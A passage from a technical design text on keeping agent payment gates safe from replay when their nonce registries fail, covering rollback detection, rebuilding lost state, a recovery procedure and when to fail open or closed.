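Splitting the budget in advance offers the same protection, because a standby gate with its own share doesn't need a copy of the first gate's records.

### Detecting a rollback

A store's contents don't show whether somebody has restored an old copy. The entries are all genuine, and even a signature over the whole database remains valid. The same problem weakens enclaves designed to sign only once per authorization. An enclave's owner controls the disk where its state is saved, and can restore yesterday's copy and restart the enclave.

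The usual remedy is to number every saved state and keep the latest number outside the registry. If the registry restarts at state 1,040 and the outside record shows 1,052, twelve updates are missing and the gate should stay closed. This check is reliable only if the outside record is updated before the gate forwards a payment.

ROTE, a research system from 2017, spreads this task over enclaves on several machines that keep each other's counters. An attacker has to reset all of them to hide a rollback. ROTE avoids the counter built into Intel processors partly because it was slow and its memory wore out after roughly a million writes, or about three days at four writes a second. Nimble, from 2023, offers similar protection as a cloud service. It keeps most of the data in ordinary cloud storage, while small programs in enclaves hold a fingerprint of the latest state. The cloud provider can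 replace the machines that run these programs without losing the protection.

Such a system makes most sense where the operator might cheat. A company worried only about its own mistakes can keep the number in a second database, as long as its backup software doesn't restore the two databases together. Either way, the number shows that entries are missing but not which ones.

### What an operator can rebuild

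A public ledger's history includes its nullifier set, so a Zcash node that loses its database can download the blocks again and collect every nullifier from them. The nonces in EIP-3009 payments and the nullifiers in ERC-8380's Guard can be recovered the same way. Recovery works only while somebody keeps the old blocks. Under Tachyon, that would be the synchronization services or an archive.

A private registry has no such public copy. Its operator has to rely on backups, the gate's audit log and the records of the companies that received the requests. If the registry stores keyed hashes, losing the key is as bad as losing the registry.

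Losing the issuer's counter is a different fault. For example, an ERC-8380 orchestrator might issue credentials 18, 19 and 20 to an agent before an administrator restores a backup that ends at 17. The next credential then gets index 18 again, with the same salt and therefore the same nullifier as the old one. If the agent has already used the old credential, the Guard rejects the new one. Otherwise, only one of the two actions can go ahead. No payment is made twice in either case, but a carrier may go unpaid.

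The orchestrator can recover from this because the registered indexes are public, so it can read the highest one from the blockchain and continue from there. An issuer with a private counter can instead reserve numbers in blocks, a method that designers of hash-based signatures also use. It writes "1,000" to disk before it issues number 0, and "2,000" before it issues number 1,000. After a crash, it starts at the last number on the disk and skips the rest of the block. Reserving blocks doesn't protect against restoring an old backup, so an administrator who restores one has to move the counter past every number the issuer could have used.

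Losing an issuer's record of user decisions can do more damage, because it allows semantic replay even if the nonce registry is intact.

### Recovery in order

1. **Stop.** Close every gate that uses the damaged store, turn off automatic restarts, and save a copy of each replica before anyone changes it. The old primary must also stay offline, because a gate that still reaches it would be checking a different list.
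2. **Wait out the longest validity window.** For short-lived tokens, the wait is as long as the gate normally keeps an entry (the window plus twice the clock tolerance), counted from the moment the last gate closed.
3. **Void what is left.** Replace the issuer's signing key and have all gates reject the old one, or put an *epoch* number in every authorization and raise it by one.
4. **Rebuild from receivers' records.** Ask banks, shops and cloud platforms what they have carried out since the last reliable entry, and mark those authorizations as used.
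5. **Resume.** First present an authorization that somebody has already used, and check that the gate refuses it.

If all permissions expire within minutes, steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary for preventing replay. The gate can start with an empty registry after the wait, because it will reject every old token as expired. If replacing the key is quick and voids every old token, the operator can skip most of the wait. A short delay is still useful, because payments that left the gate just before the crash may not have reached the bank yet.

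Step 3 also voids unused permissions. The issuer will have to replace them, but should wait until after step 4, since otherwise it could replace a permission whose payment has already gone through. Users who signed AP2 mandates themselves would each have to approve again, so it may be better to keep those mandates on hold and restore their records one by one. The gates must also store the epoch number outside the database that failed. If the same backup restores both, the gates return to the old epoch and accept the old permissions.

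Receivers' records show only what took effect. If the gate accepted a nonce but the bank has no matching transfer, the request may have failed or may still be on its way. Under Schrock's restart rule, the gate must treat the outcome as unknown until the bank gives an authoritative answer. A shop that kept no identifiers may not be able to tell two identical 40-dollar orders apart, which is another reason to send the nonce with every payment.

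### When to refuse and when to accept the risk

Lan et al. and Schrock both have the gate refuse a request if it can't complete the check. This prevents duplicates, but a failed store then stops every agent behind the gate.

The failover in the table at the start of this section reopened 50 mandates. If each pays for a 5-cent call to a data service, replaying all of them costs 2.50 dollars, while closing the gate for 70 seconds holds up 70,000 calls, so it makes sense to keep the gate open. If each mandate is a 500-dollar transfer, replaying the same 50 could cost 25,000 dollars, and a 70-second delay will rarely matter to the payees. These figures assume that the new primary works. If the gate stops checking for replays, the possible loss is no longer limited to those 50 mandates.

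| Action | While the store is unreachable | After the store has lost entries |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a leaked key by its identifier | go ahead, because a repeat changes nothing | go ahead |
| Metered calls and routine reminders | go ahead and log them | resume at once and correct the bills later |
| Small refunds to known customers | go ahead up to a fixed total for each gate | wait out the window |
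| A 500-dollar bank transfer | hold it | wait, then check with the bank |
| Deleting data without a backup, an irreversible payment, disclosing a secret | refuse | ask for a new approval once the outcome of the old one is certain |

If an agent has to cancel a leaked key during an attack, the gate should allow the request even when its registry is down, because refusing would do more harm than a repeated cancellation. The gate should still check the request's signature and scope.

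An attacker may cause the outage deliberately. If a gate is known to let refunds through when its store is down, a thief with one copied mandate can flood the store with traffic and then use the mandate repeatedly. The gate therefore has to keep the fixed total in its own permanent storage, where neither an outage nor a restart resets it. With five gates and a limit of 200 dollars each, a thief can take at most 1,000 dollars during one outage.
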